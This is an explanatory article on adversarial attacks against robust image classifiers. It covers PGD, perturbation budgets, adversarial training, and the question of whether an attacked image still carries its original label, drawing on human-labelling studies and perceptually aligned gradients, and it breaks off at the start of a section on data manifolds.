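# When adversarial attacks on robust image classifiers change the true label

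## How attacks on image classifiers are made and scored

An adversarial attack on an image classifier deliberately alters an image to change the classifier's answer. In the best-known example, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) added faint computed noise to a photograph of a panda, and the classifier's answer became "gibbon". The altered photograph still looks like a panda to people, so the new answer is a mistake.

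Later work used larger alterations, and classifiers trained to withstand small ones. Under those conditions, an attack sometimes produces a picture in which people no longer see a panda, or clearly see another animal. The classifier's changed answer may then match what the picture now shows, but the usual scoring rule still compares it with the original label, the class the image had before the attack.

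### Scores, losses and input gradients

A classifier receives a digital image as a list of numbers. In CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cat, horse and truck, each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. A photograph from ImageNet, a much larger collection with a thousand classes, has 150,528 numbers at the common size of 224 × 224 pixels. Each number ranges from 0 to 1, usually in steps of 1/255, because image files commonly store it in eight bits.

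From these numbers the classifier computes one score $z_k$ for each class $k$, and its answer is the class with the highest score. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A loss function then measures how badly the probabilities fit a given label $y$. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, $L = -\log p_y$. The loss is about 0.01 when the classifier gives $y$ a probability of 99%, and about 4.6 when it gives $y$ a probability of 1%.

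During ordinary training, a program computes how a small change in each of the model's parameters would affect the loss, then adjusts the parameters to reduce it. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed and computes how a small change in each pixel value would affect the loss. The result is the input gradient, written $\nabla_x L$. It contains one number for every pixel value, and the sign of that number indicates whether raising or lowering the value would increase the loss. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for training neural networks, computes all 150,528 numbers in a single pass.

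Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write the input gradient out for the cross-entropy loss:

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{k} p_k \nabla_x z_k \;-\; \nabla_x z_y$$

The sum includes the label $y$, so the score of $y$ appears twice, with a total weight of $p_y - 1$, which is negative. A small step along the gradient therefore lowers that score and raises the scores of the other classes, each in proportion to the probability that the classifier already gives it. If the classifier gives an image of a cat a small probability of being a dog and almost none of being a truck, the step raises the dog score more than the truck score.

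The attack on the panda took one such step. Goodfellow and colleagues moved every pixel value by the same small amount $\varepsilon$, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. They also proposed an explanation for why such a small change is enough. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, moving every input by $\varepsilon$ in the worst direction shifts the output by $\varepsilon m n$. The shift therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel moves by more than $\varepsilon$.

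### Projected gradient descent

One step is crude, because the gradient changes as the image does. The standard attack repeats the step many times and keeps the image inside a permitted region around the original. Its name is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the reference method for both attack and defence. With $\Delta$ for the set of permitted alterations, $\alpha$ for the step size and $\Pi$ for the projection, the update from step $t$ to step $t+1$ is

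$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\Delta}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y))\big)$$

In words:

1. Start at the original image $x$, or at a random point in the permitted region around it.
2. Compute the input gradient at the current image.
3. Move each pixel value by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If the new image lies outside the permitted region, replace it with the nearest image inside, and go back to step 2.

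Suppose a pixel value starts at 100 on the scale from 0 to 255, the attack may change it by at most 8, and each step moves it by 2. If the gradient points upwards every time, the value goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108. The next step would take it to 110, and the projection puts it back to 108. (The word "descent" is a little confusing here, since the loss climbs. The attack descends on the negative of the loss.)

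This version is untargeted: it drives the image away from the label $y$ and leaves open which class the classifier will choose instead. In a targeted attack the attacker picks a class $t$ in advance and lowers the loss for that class. Only two things change in the formula, the label and the sign of the step. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review of the field, sets the one-step versions side by side:

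$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x,y)) \quad\text{(untargeted)}$$

$$x' = x - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x,t)) \quad\text{(targeted)}$$

An untargeted attack has one goal for each image, but a targeted attack can use a different target label in separate runs on the same image, such as "cat", "frog" or "crab" for a photograph of a dog.

### Budgets

The budget is the largest alteration that an attack may make, and it sets the size of the permitted region. What a given budget allows depends on how alterations are measured. Most research uses a norm, a mathematical measure of the length of a list of numbers. An attack that keeps its pixel changes within a budget measured this way is called an Lp attack, and two norms are used most often.

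The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The usual L-infinity budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, about 3% of the full range, so a value of 100 out of 255 can rise to at most 108. An attack can change all 3,072 values in an image by up to that amount at the same time.

The L2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length of the alteration, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An L2 limit restricts the alteration's overall size but not how it is distributed across the image. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, trained classifiers to withstand alterations of length 3 on 224 × 224 images, then attacked them with limits up to and beyond 30. Spread evenly over all 150,528 values, a length of 3 comes to about 2/255 per value, and a length of 30 to about 20/255. If the changes are concentrated instead,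 a length of 3 can turn three black pixels white, and a length of 30 can turn 300 white, a patch of roughly 17 by 17.

A distance of 30 is small compared with the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs, which Gaziv and colleagues put at about 130. They put the greatest possible distance between two images of this size at about 388. They also estimated that people can still recognize objects after random alterations of up to 30. But an attack's alterations are not random, so the estimate does not show what people will see after an attack.

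Budgets in different norms, or at different image sizes, cannot be compared directly. If an attack changes every value of a CIFAR-10 image by the full 8/255, the change has an L2 length of about 1.7, while the usual L2 budget for the same images is 0.5.

### Adversarial training and robust accuracy

The main defence uses the attack as part of training. Mądry and colleagues formulated adversarial training as a minimisation over a maximisation:

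$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $\delta$ for the alteration, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over images and their labels. The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the permitted alteration with the highest loss for each training image. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the attacked images. In practice the two alternate. PGD attacks a batch of images, the training program adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered images, and PGD then attacks the next batch using the updated model. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps of size 2 with a budget of 8, on the scale from 0 to 255. The result is a robust model, meaning a classifier trained to give the same answer when an image is altered within the budget.

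Training on attacks that take less computation produces less robust networks. Goodfellow and colleagues mixed one-step attacks into the training of a network for handwritten digits, and its error rate on such attacks fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. But when Mądry and colleagues later trained networks on one-step attacks with a large budget, the networks overfitted to those attacks and had no resistance to PGD.

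The standard measure of success is robust accuracy. For $n$ test images $x_i$ with original labels $y_i$, and with $F(x)$ for the class that the model assigns to $x$, it is

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[F(x_i+\delta) = y_i \text{ for every } \delta\in\Delta\big]$$

The bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. An image therefore counts as correct only if the model gives the original label under every permitted alteration. Leaving the image unchanged is one of those alterations, so robust accuracy can never exceed accuracy on unaltered images.

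Researchers can't try every permitted alteration, so they run attacks and count the images on which the attacks fail. This count is an upper bound on the number of images that would withstand every permitted alteration, because a better attack might have succeeded on some of them. For example, the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, but its accuracy was 56.1% under a one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% under twenty steps.

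PGD can also stall. When a classifier gives the original label a probability very close to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and a model that is only overconfident looks robust. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to guard against such failures. It runs four attacks in a fixed order: two improved versions of PGD, one of which replaces the cross-entropy loss, a method that searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and an attack that doesn't use gradients. They tested more than 50 published classifiers with it, and in nearly every case found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had claimed.

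The public leaderboard RobustBench now uses AutoAttack as its standard test. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) introduced the leaderboard in *RobustBench*, with fixed budgets that include 8/255 and 0.5 for CIFAR-10. On the L-infinity version of the CIFAR-10 test, a model from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reached 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% accuracy on unaltered images. Taken at face value, these figures mean that AutoAttack caused errors on about a fifth of the test images that the model had classified correctly before the attack.

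### The label that the score takes for granted

Some attacks, called non-Lp attacks, have a budget in a unit other than a pixel norm. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) includes a warp, which shifts the contents of the image along a smooth field of small displacements, and an artificial fog, whose shape the attack optimises. Other attacks are unrestricted, which means they have no norm bound and are limited only by the requirement that people still see the intended class. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) uses a generator, a network that produces a picture from a list of random numbers and a requested class. Instead of altering an existing photograph, the attack searches those input numbers for a picture that the attacked classifier would assign to a different class.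 *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which attackers could submit any picture of a bird or a bicycle. Human judges had to look at every picture before it could count, because a submitted picture need not be close to one that was already labelled.

Researchers who use Lp attacks don't have to label the altered images, because each one inherits the label of its original. In the formula for robust accuracy, $y_i$ is that original label, whatever $\delta$ does to the picture. The score is therefore sound only if the original label still applies to every image that the attack may produce. Croce and colleagues write that the permitted set is typically chosen so that every image in it has $y$ as its true label, and they take their perturbation budgets from earlier literature on the understanding that changes within them should not alter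 the label. Goodfellow and colleagues had already remarked in 2014 that adversarial training replaces the human labeller with a rule that copies labels from nearby points.

The assumption is certainly false for a large enough budget. Mądry and colleagues note that an attacker who may change each pixel value by more than 0.5 can turn every test image into the same uniform grey. A classifier gives identical images the same label, so with ten equally common classes its robust accuracy cannot exceed 10%. An earlier paper had reported 70% at a budget of 0.7. That figure can only reflect a weak attack, and even the true robust accuracy at that budget would not measure how well the classifier recognizes images.

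Perturbation budgets much too small to turn an image grey can also break the assumption that the true label stays the same. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, show a handwritten 3 that people read as a 5 after 20 pixels are changed. Robust accuracy is still scored against the original label, so the answer "3" counts as right and "5" counts as wrong, just as "8" would. A classifier that always agreed with human readers would have a robust accuracy of zero on a test set made up entirely of such altered digits.

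## What counts as the true label of an altered image

If 20 changed pixels turn a handwritten 3 into a 5, the claim that "5" is now the right answer needs a standard other than the original label. Formal work assumes one: an oracle, an ideal labeller that gives the correct answer for any picture. Tramèr and colleagues write it as a function:

$$\mathcal{O}: \mathbb{R}^d \to \{1,\dots,C\}\cup\{\bot\}$$

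The oracle takes an image with $d$ pixel values and returns one of the $C$ classes or $\bot$, which means "no class". In a digit task, it returns $\bot$ for a picture of a shoe or of static.

The oracle's label is assumed to match the given label for every image in the dataset. The oracle also labels images that could never have been in the dataset. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives the example of classifying images as pandas or wombats, with the label 0 for nonsensical pictures. A panda photograph with added noise is no longer a photograph, so it lies outside the distribution of photographs that defines the task. But a person would still call it a panda, so its true label is "panda", not 0.

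In the broadest sense, an adversarial example is any input $x'$ that an attacker has made so that the model's answer $F(x')$ differs from $\mathcal{O}(x')$. Taken literally, this definition includes every image of static, because the oracle returns $\bot$ for static and an ordinary classifier always names a class. Tramèr and colleagues state a narrower goal for robust classification, that the model should agree with the oracle wherever the oracle assigns a class.

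*A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples* (2016) defines the oracle as a noise-free process that generates the true labels for a particular task, and adds that for images it is often a group of human annotators. Nobody can consult a noise-free oracle. Real annotators are not noise-free, and it isn't obvious that their opinion should determine the true label.

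### Candidates for the truth

One candidate is the class of the object that was in front of the camera. People make mistakes and fall for optical illusions, so Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, argues for an absolute standard of correct behaviour, with human labellers as perhaps the best approximation to it. He gives the example of an apple he photographed in a mesh bag. He knew it was an apple, but his family could tell only that the picture showed fruit, and "apple" was their best guess.

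The true label could also be the one most people would give the altered image. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) similarly defines the oracle label as the one a human is likely to assign, and notes that a perturbation can make it differ from the original label.

The true label could also be what one person sees at a glance, since a driver may have no time for more. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed people attacked images for about a fifteenth of a second. They object to any definition of error as a departure from human judgement, because it would make adversarial examples for humans impossible. This objection rules out checking a glance against itself, but it is weaker if judgements made with unlimited time can correct those made at a glance. Elsayed and colleagues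 rely on this comparison when they conclude that they fooled their viewers and did not change the true class. They concede that an attack on people with unlimited time would need a better source of truth than human labelling.

Finally, the owner of the task can decide the true label. In the bird-or-bicycle contest, Brown and colleagues rule that a toy bird or a painting of a bird does not count as a bird, but a photorealistic rendering does. A review board can overrule the human judges in exceptional cases. These rules depend on what the contest is meant to test, so nobody could work them out from the pictures alone.

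### Where the candidates disagree

For an ordinary photograph of a cat, all of these definitions give the same answer. Suppose that an attack repaints the cat as a dog in small steps. If the true label is the object photographed, it is still "cat" at the last step, when no trace of the cat is left. If the final file is identical, pixel for pixel, to a photograph of a real dog, then two identical files have different true labels, and no classifier that receives only pixels can get both right. What most people see changes along the way, but they will disagree about the images in the middle of the series. Such changes do not always require large alterations. Tramèr and colleagues cite an alteration of 16/255 per pixel value that makes a cat look like the print on a shower curtain, which is also an ImageNet class. A random alteration of the same size has no visible meaning.

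Suppose an attack adds artificial fog to a photograph of a truck until nobody can see the truck. A driver would still want the answer "truck", but a labeller who goes by the picture would return $\bot$. A classifier can only guess the original label, because the pixels no longer contain the information needed to identify the truck. Task owners differ even about partial cover. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) reports that the people who checked ImageNet's labels had instructions to ignore clutter and occlusion. Brown and colleagues' contest rules reject any picture in which something covers part of the bird or bicycle. A truck half hidden in fog would therefore keep its label under ImageNet's instructions, but the contest's rules would exclude the picture.

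The true label of a digit halfway between a 4 and a 9 depends on what its writer intended, since there is no photographed object to check. A small change to an image can produce such a digit. Goodfellow compared digits in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, leaving out the 1s because many of them look like 7s. The closest pair from different classes was a 4 and a 9 with an L2 distance of 2.83, so an even blend of the two is about 1.4 from each. By comparison, random noise with an L2 norm of 4.8 left another 4 perfectly readable.

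A computer-generated digit has no writer whose intention could settle its label. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, generated digits that neural networks found hard to place between two classes, and collected 116,715 answers from 246 people on 19,943 of them. Some people saw a 3 where others saw a 5. Some of the disagreement came from stable differences between people. A model tuned to one participant's answers predicted them about 5 percentage points better than a model tuned to the whole group, and the individual tuning helped for 241 of the 246 participants. A majority vote discards these differences and treats a consistent minority reading as a mistake. People also disagree about the colours in "the dress", a photograph that *Adversarial Gain* (2018) mentions as a possible adversarial example for humans, but in that case someone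 could check the colours of the actual dress.

Elsayed and colleagues admit that it is "philosophically difficult to define the real object class" for a picture that never had a real object. They add that a perturbed photograph probably no longer corresponds to any natural physical scene, so the difficulty extends to attacked photographs. They follow the usual convention of keeping the clean image's label. This convention can't be applied to a picture made from scratch, which has no clean original. Song and colleagues' generator, for example, receives a requested class, but the picture it produces may not show that class.

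People's judgement of the altered image is the only standard available for every image. Researchers can measure it as the human label, which is the class people assign to the image after the attack under a stated agreement rule. This label is a rough stand-in for the oracle. If fewer people agree than the rule requires, the image has no human label, whether they saw nothing in it or saw two different things.

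### The possible outcomes of an attack

People and the model might both call a photograph a cat before the attack. Afterwards, the model may answer "cat" or another label, such as "dog", and people may see a cat, a dog, some other animal or nothing clear.

| What people see after the attack | The model still answers "cat" | The model now answers "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| A cat | Resisted attack | Sensitivity-based adversarial example |
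| A dog | Invariance-based adversarial example | Shared change |
| A frog | Invariance-based adversarial example | Divergent change |
| No clear class | Kept answer on an ambiguous image | Changed answer on an ambiguous image |

The panda image misclassified as a "gibbon" is a sensitivity-based adversarial example because the prediction changed but the human label did not. The altered 3 that people read as a 5 is an invariance-based adversarial example if the model still classifies it as a 3. Tramèr and colleagues exclude images without a class from the invariance-based type, so a cat image blurred beyond recognition does not qualify even if the model still classifies it as a cat.

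The images in the lower three rows are invalid because they no longer show their original class. Bartoldson and colleagues call such an image deceptive if it shows an object of another class and ambiguous if it shows none clearly. Their count of deceptive images includes only those on which the model and most of their human labellers gave the same wrong answer, which is the shared change in the table.

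Robust accuracy depends only on the classifier's label, so an alteration that changes both the classifier's and the human observer's label counts as an error. *Synthesizing Unrestricted False Positive Adversarial Objects Using Generative Models* (2020) instead treats an alteration that fools both as a failed attack.

### Three definitions of adversarial error

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the formal definitions in the literature by what they compare the model's answer with. For an original image $x$ and an altered image $x'$ within the budget, the model makes an adversarial error if

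$$F(x') \neq \mathcal{O}(x) \quad\text{(corrupted instance)}$$

$$F(x') \neq F(x) \quad\text{(prediction change)}$$

$$F(x') \neq \mathcal{O}(x') \quad\text{(error region)}$$

The corrupted-instance definition, which robust accuracy uses, compares the model's answer on the altered image with the original label. The name fits the fog case, where the task is to recover the truth about a scene from a damaged picture. The prediction-change definition compares the answer with the model's own answer before the attack, so it involves no true label. The error-region definition compares the answer with the oracle's label for the altered image.

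Suppose that an attack has redrawn a photograph of a cat so thoroughly that the oracle now returns "dog". Four models classify the photograph before and after:

| Answer before → after | Corrupted instance | Prediction change | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat → dog | error | error | no error |
| cat → cat | no error | no error | error |
| dog → dog | error | no error | no error |
| frog → cat | no error | error | error |

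No two columns match. Diochnos and colleagues also describe a stricter definition, which counts an answer as an error only if it differs from both the original label and the oracle's new label. None of the four models makes an error under this definition, but a model that answered "frog" after the attack would.

The three definitions agree when the model classifies the original image correctly and the alteration leaves the true label unchanged. Both conditions hold for the panda. Redrawing the cat changed its true label, so a perfect classifier, with $F$ equal to $\mathcal{O}$ on every image, makes no error under the error-region definition but fails under the other two.

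Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, give an extreme case in which a string of bits is labelled "odd" or "even" by its number of ones. The string 1011 has three ones, so its label is "odd". Flipping any bit changes the correct label to "even". An attacker who can flip a single bit can therefore make a perfect classifier's output differ from the original label on every string, so its corrupted-instance error rate is 100%.

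The definitions can also make a model look more robust than it is. Diochnos and colleagues analysed rules that output "yes" only if certain bits in a random string are all 1. Suppose the true rule requires 4 particular bits, and a model has learned to require those 4 and 96 others. By their formula, an attacker needs to flip 50 bits on average to change the model's answer, so the model looks very robust under prediction change. But on average two flips are enough to set the 4 relevant bits to 1, which makes the correct answer "yes" while the model almost certainly still answers "no".

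The two definitions that use the oracle favour opposite behaviour as the attacker's budget grows. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) points out that when an attacker may turn any input into any other, the best model under the corrupted-instance definition gives every input the same answer. Under the error-region definition, the best model is the true labelling function. The corrupted-instance definition remains in use because it needs no new labels. *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (2022) argues that the choice should depend on the problem. The original label suits classes with a wide margin between them, while the oracle's label for the altered image suits tasks in which many examples lie near a boundary. Diochnos and colleagues use the error-region definition by default and regard the others as possible approximations when the altered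 image's true label is unavailable.

### How labelling rules change the human label

Applying the error-region definition requires asking people what they see, and their answers depend on how the question is asked, even for unaltered photographs. ImageNet's annotators saw a class name with a grid of candidate images and selected those that contained an object of that class, without knowing the other classes. Tsipras and colleagues instead asked people to choose among several plausible labels for each of 10,000 ImageNet pictures. They identified 2,156 pictures with more than one object, and in 650 of these most annotators chose a main object other than the one in ImageNet's label. Even when a picture had only one object, annotators who judged each label separately often accepted several mutually exclusive labels. Similarly, if a picture of a cat is partly altered to look like a dog, one group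 might say yes when asked whether it shows a cat, and another might say yes when asked whether it shows a dog.

The alternative labels offered also affect how often people agree with the machine. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, reported that people could pick out the label a machine had given to apparently meaningless patterns. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, repeated the test with ten of the patterns and four labels for each, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. People picked the machine's label 49.8% of the time when the alternatives were chosen at random, but only 28.5% of the time when all the alternatives shared some visible feature with the pattern. For a fluorescent orange curve that the machine called a volcano, for example, those alternatives were a lighter, a missile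 and a table lamp. The pictures were the same in both conditions, so much of the apparent agreement came from people ruling out the other options.

An image's label also depends on how many people must agree on it. Suppose eleven pictures change gradually from a cat to a dog. The share of people who answer "dog" rises from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points, and everyone else answers "cat". If the most common answer wins, five pictures are cats, five are dogs and one is a tie. Tramèr and colleagues used a threshold of 70% to decide whether an alteration had changed a digit's label. With that threshold, four pictures are cats, four are dogs and three have no label. Under the unanimity rule of the bird-or-bicycle contest, only the first and last pictures have a label.

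Unanimity also becomes stricter with more judges. Brown and colleagues require at least three. If each judge independently has a 90% chance of answering "dog", three judges all do so 73% of the time, and forty judges only about 1.5% of the time.

Bartoldson and colleagues used a much less strict standard because they were asking only whether an attacked image still showed its original class. Three members of their team and the AI model GPT-4 labelled the images. They counted an image as valid if two of the four labellers gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. An image can pass this test even if the other two people are confident that it shows something else.

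Experimenters use short viewing times because they make errors more likely. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* describes brief exposure as a way to make people sensitive to parts of an image that might otherwise not affect their decision. An answer given after a brief look can show that an alteration influences perception, but it is poor evidence that the picture has changed class. Elsayed and colleagues found that people often mistook one altered image of a spider for a snake at a glance, although their alterations generally did not change people's answers when viewing time was unlimited.

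Diochnos and colleagues remark that viewers of such images might well have answered "I do not know" if allowed to. The contest's questionnaire lets judges answer "definitely" or "I'm not sure" in either direction, and a single unsure judge is enough to reject the image. Wei and colleagues offered only the digits 0 to 9, so a person who saw no digit still had to name one.

Without an "unsure" option, a picture can get a label when it should have none. Suppose that 40% of viewers see a cat in a badly damaged picture and 60% see nothing. If they must choose between "cat" and "dog", and those who see nothing guess evenly, 70% will answer "cat" and the picture will meet a 70% threshold. If those who see nothing answer "unsure" instead, only 40% will answer "cat" and the picture will have no human label.

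## Why attacks on robust models draw recognisable objects

An attack can change the human label only if it visibly changes what the picture shows, and attacks on ordinary classifiers rarely do. If an attacker runs targeted PGD against an ordinary classifier on a photograph of a dog, with "bird" as the target, the changes look like faint static and the photograph still shows a dog. The same attack on a robust classifier can add a beak and feathers if the budget is large enough, and other targets can add fur or a wheel. The photograph, budget and attack program are the same in both runs, so the difference must come from the classifier's input gradients.

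### Perceptually aligned gradients

A classifier has perceptually aligned gradients if following its input gradients towards a class adds features that people recognise as belonging to that class. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, credit the term to a 2019 paper by Kaur and colleagues. There is no agreed way to measure the property. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, judge it by eye, by running a targeted attack with a large budget and looking for features of the target class in the result. By that test, saying that a model has aligned gradients only means that attacks on it draw recognisable objects, and doesn't explain why they do.

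Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) first brought the effect to wide notice in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. They displayed input gradients as pictures after only scaling and clipping them. The gradients of ordinary networks looked like noise, while those of adversarially trained networks followed edges and other visible parts of the object. They then ran PGD with budgets far above those used in training. Attacks on ordinary networks still produced noisy copies of the original, but attacks on robust networks often produced what looked like a member of another class. The researchers judged this themselves from example images and did not collect labels from other people.

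Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used the attack to generate images. For each class, they sampled a blurry patch of colours from a normal distribution fitted to photographs of that class, then ran 60 steps of targeted PGD on it. They also used the same robust classifier to fill holes in photographs, sharpen small images and turn rough sketches into realistic animals. The classifier had not been trained to produce images, and it classified only 45% of ImageNet photographs correctly.

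Both groups used budgets many times larger than those in training. The last column below shows how much each pixel value would change if an attack spread its whole L2 budget evenly, assuming ImageNet images are 224 × 224.

| Demonstration | L2 budget in training | L2 budget of the attack | Even change per value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsipras and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 0.314 | 4.7 | 22/255 |
| Tsipras and colleagues, nine groups of ImageNet classes | 1 | 40 | 26/255 |
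| Santurkar and colleagues, generating ImageNet pictures | 3 | 40 | 26/255 |
| Santurkar and colleagues, turning one ImageNet class into another | 3 | 60 | 39/255 |
| Santurkar and colleagues, targeted attacks on nine groups of ImageNet classes | 3.5 | 300 | 197/255 |

A budget of 300 is more than twice the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs, so it hardly restricts the attack. Tsipras and colleagues say their own budgets are large enough to change an image's true class, which would make it impossible to train a classifier against attacks of that size.

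The pictures generated by Santurkar and colleagues beat those of BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time, on one measure of realism but did much worse on another. On ImageNet, their method got an Inception Score of 259, against 233 for BigGAN. This score rewards pictures that another trained network classifies confidently. On the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images, lower is better, and their method got 36.0 against BigGAN's 7.4. They attribute the mismatch to their pictures being essentially adversarial examples, which often also fool other networks. The high Inception Score is therefore weak evidence of what people would see in the pictures.

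Later image generators use the same property. A diffusion model produces a picture by removing noise in many small steps, and a classifier's gradients can guide those steps towards a class. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) reports better pictures when the guiding classifier is robust, and *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) adversarially trains its guiding classifier for the same reason.

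### One strong feature and many weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues also describe a toy classification task that shows how adversarial training can change what an attack has to alter. Each example has a label $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and $d+1$ features:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } 0.95\\ -y & \text{with probability } 0.05\end{cases} \qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1)$$

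The first feature is strong: on its own it gives the right label 95% of the time. The other $d$ features are weak. Each has a mean of $\eta y$ and a standard deviation of 1, and $\eta$ is tiny. Take $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 2/\sqrt{d} = 0.02$. (Tsipras and colleagues use $3/\sqrt{d}$ or more, but 2 keeps the numbers round.)

One weak feature predicts the label barely better than a coin toss, but the average of 10,000 of them has a mean of $0.02y$ and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d} = 0.01$, so its sign matches the label 97.7% of the time. This is more accurate than the strong feature, so ordinary training will rely heavily on the weak ones.

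An attacker can now shift every feature by up to $\varepsilon = 0.04$. If the label is $+1$, the attacker subtracts 0.04 from each weak feature, which lowers their average from about $+0.02$ to about $-0.02$. A classifier that uses this average is then right only 2.3% of the time, even though no feature has moved by more than a twenty-fifth of its standard deviation.

A linear classifier shows how adversarial training responds to this. With weights $w_i$, it predicts the sign of $w\cdot x$, so it is correct when $y\,w\cdot x$ is positive, where $y=\pm1$ is the true label. The worst permitted attack lowers $y\,w\cdot x$ by $\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|$, as in the linear model that Goodfellow and colleagues used to explain the panda example.

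Consider what a positive weight on each kind of feature contributes on average:

- A weak feature adds $0.02\,w_i$ before the attack and loses $0.04\,w_i$ to it, a net contribution of $-0.02\,w_i$.
- The strong feature adds $0.90\,w_1$ (it is right 95% of the time and wrong 5%) and loses $0.04\,w_1$, a net contribution of $+0.86\,w_1$.

Any weight on a weak feature now does more harm than good, so adversarial training sets all 10,000 of those weights to zero. The resulting classifier uses only the sign of $x_1$. It is right 95% of the time, with or without an attack, for any $\varepsilon$ below 1. To change its answer, the attacker has to push $x_1$ across zero. That takes a change of more than 1, which is over 25 times the shift that defeated the ordinary classifier.

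The input gradient of a linear score is its list of weights. The ordinary classifier's gradient therefore has thousands of small entries, and an attack that follows it makes thousands of small changes. The robust classifier's gradient has a single nonzero entry, at $x_1$. If $x_1$ represents a visible feature, such as a beak, then an attack on the robust classifier has to add or remove the beak.

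### What the toy model leaves out

Tsipras and colleagues call the strong feature robust, but their mathematics does not show that people can see it. They argue separately that people ignore small pixel changes, so a classifier trained to ignore them should come closer to human vision. But a classifier can ignore the same changes as people and still rely on different features. For example, Santurkar and colleagues trained a classifier to tell horses from zebras under L-infinity attacks. It appeared to associate "horse" with blue sky, and using it to turn zebras into horses did not work as intended.

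The toy model also makes it harder to say whether the classifier is wrong. After the attack, the weak features look just as they would for a real example of the other class. Suppose $x_1 = +1$ and the weak features average $-0.02$. The weak features then favour the label $-1$ by about 3,000 to 1, while the strong feature favours $+1$ by 19 to 1. By the statistics of the task, $-1$ is therefore much the better answer, and it counts as an error only when judged against the original label or by a person who can't see the weak features.

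Real images also differ in structure. No single pixel in a photograph works as a strong feature. A beak is a pattern across many pixels, and a deep network learns which patterns to compute as well as how much weight to give them. Tsipras and colleagues came closest to testing the derivation on real images with a linear classifier for handwritten 5s and 7s, in which each pixel is a feature. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels almost uncorrelated with the label, while adversarial training gave weight only to pixels whose correlation was above a threshold that depended on the budget, as the derivation predicts.

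After adversarial training, the toy classifier loses no accuracy to small attacks, but deep networks still lose a lot. A CIFAR-10 network that Tsipras and colleagues trained against a budget of 8/255 classified 79.6% of unaltered images correctly but only 41.9% under attack. Their ordinary network did much worse under attack, falling from 92.2% to zero.

### Directions along and away from real photographs

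Another explanation is geometric. Almost every possible grid of pixel values looks like static. Photographs occupy a thin, curved region of the space of all grids, which researchers call the data manifold. Most directions from a photograph lead off the manifold, towards noise, but a few lead to other plausible photographs, such as one with longer fur or a turned head.

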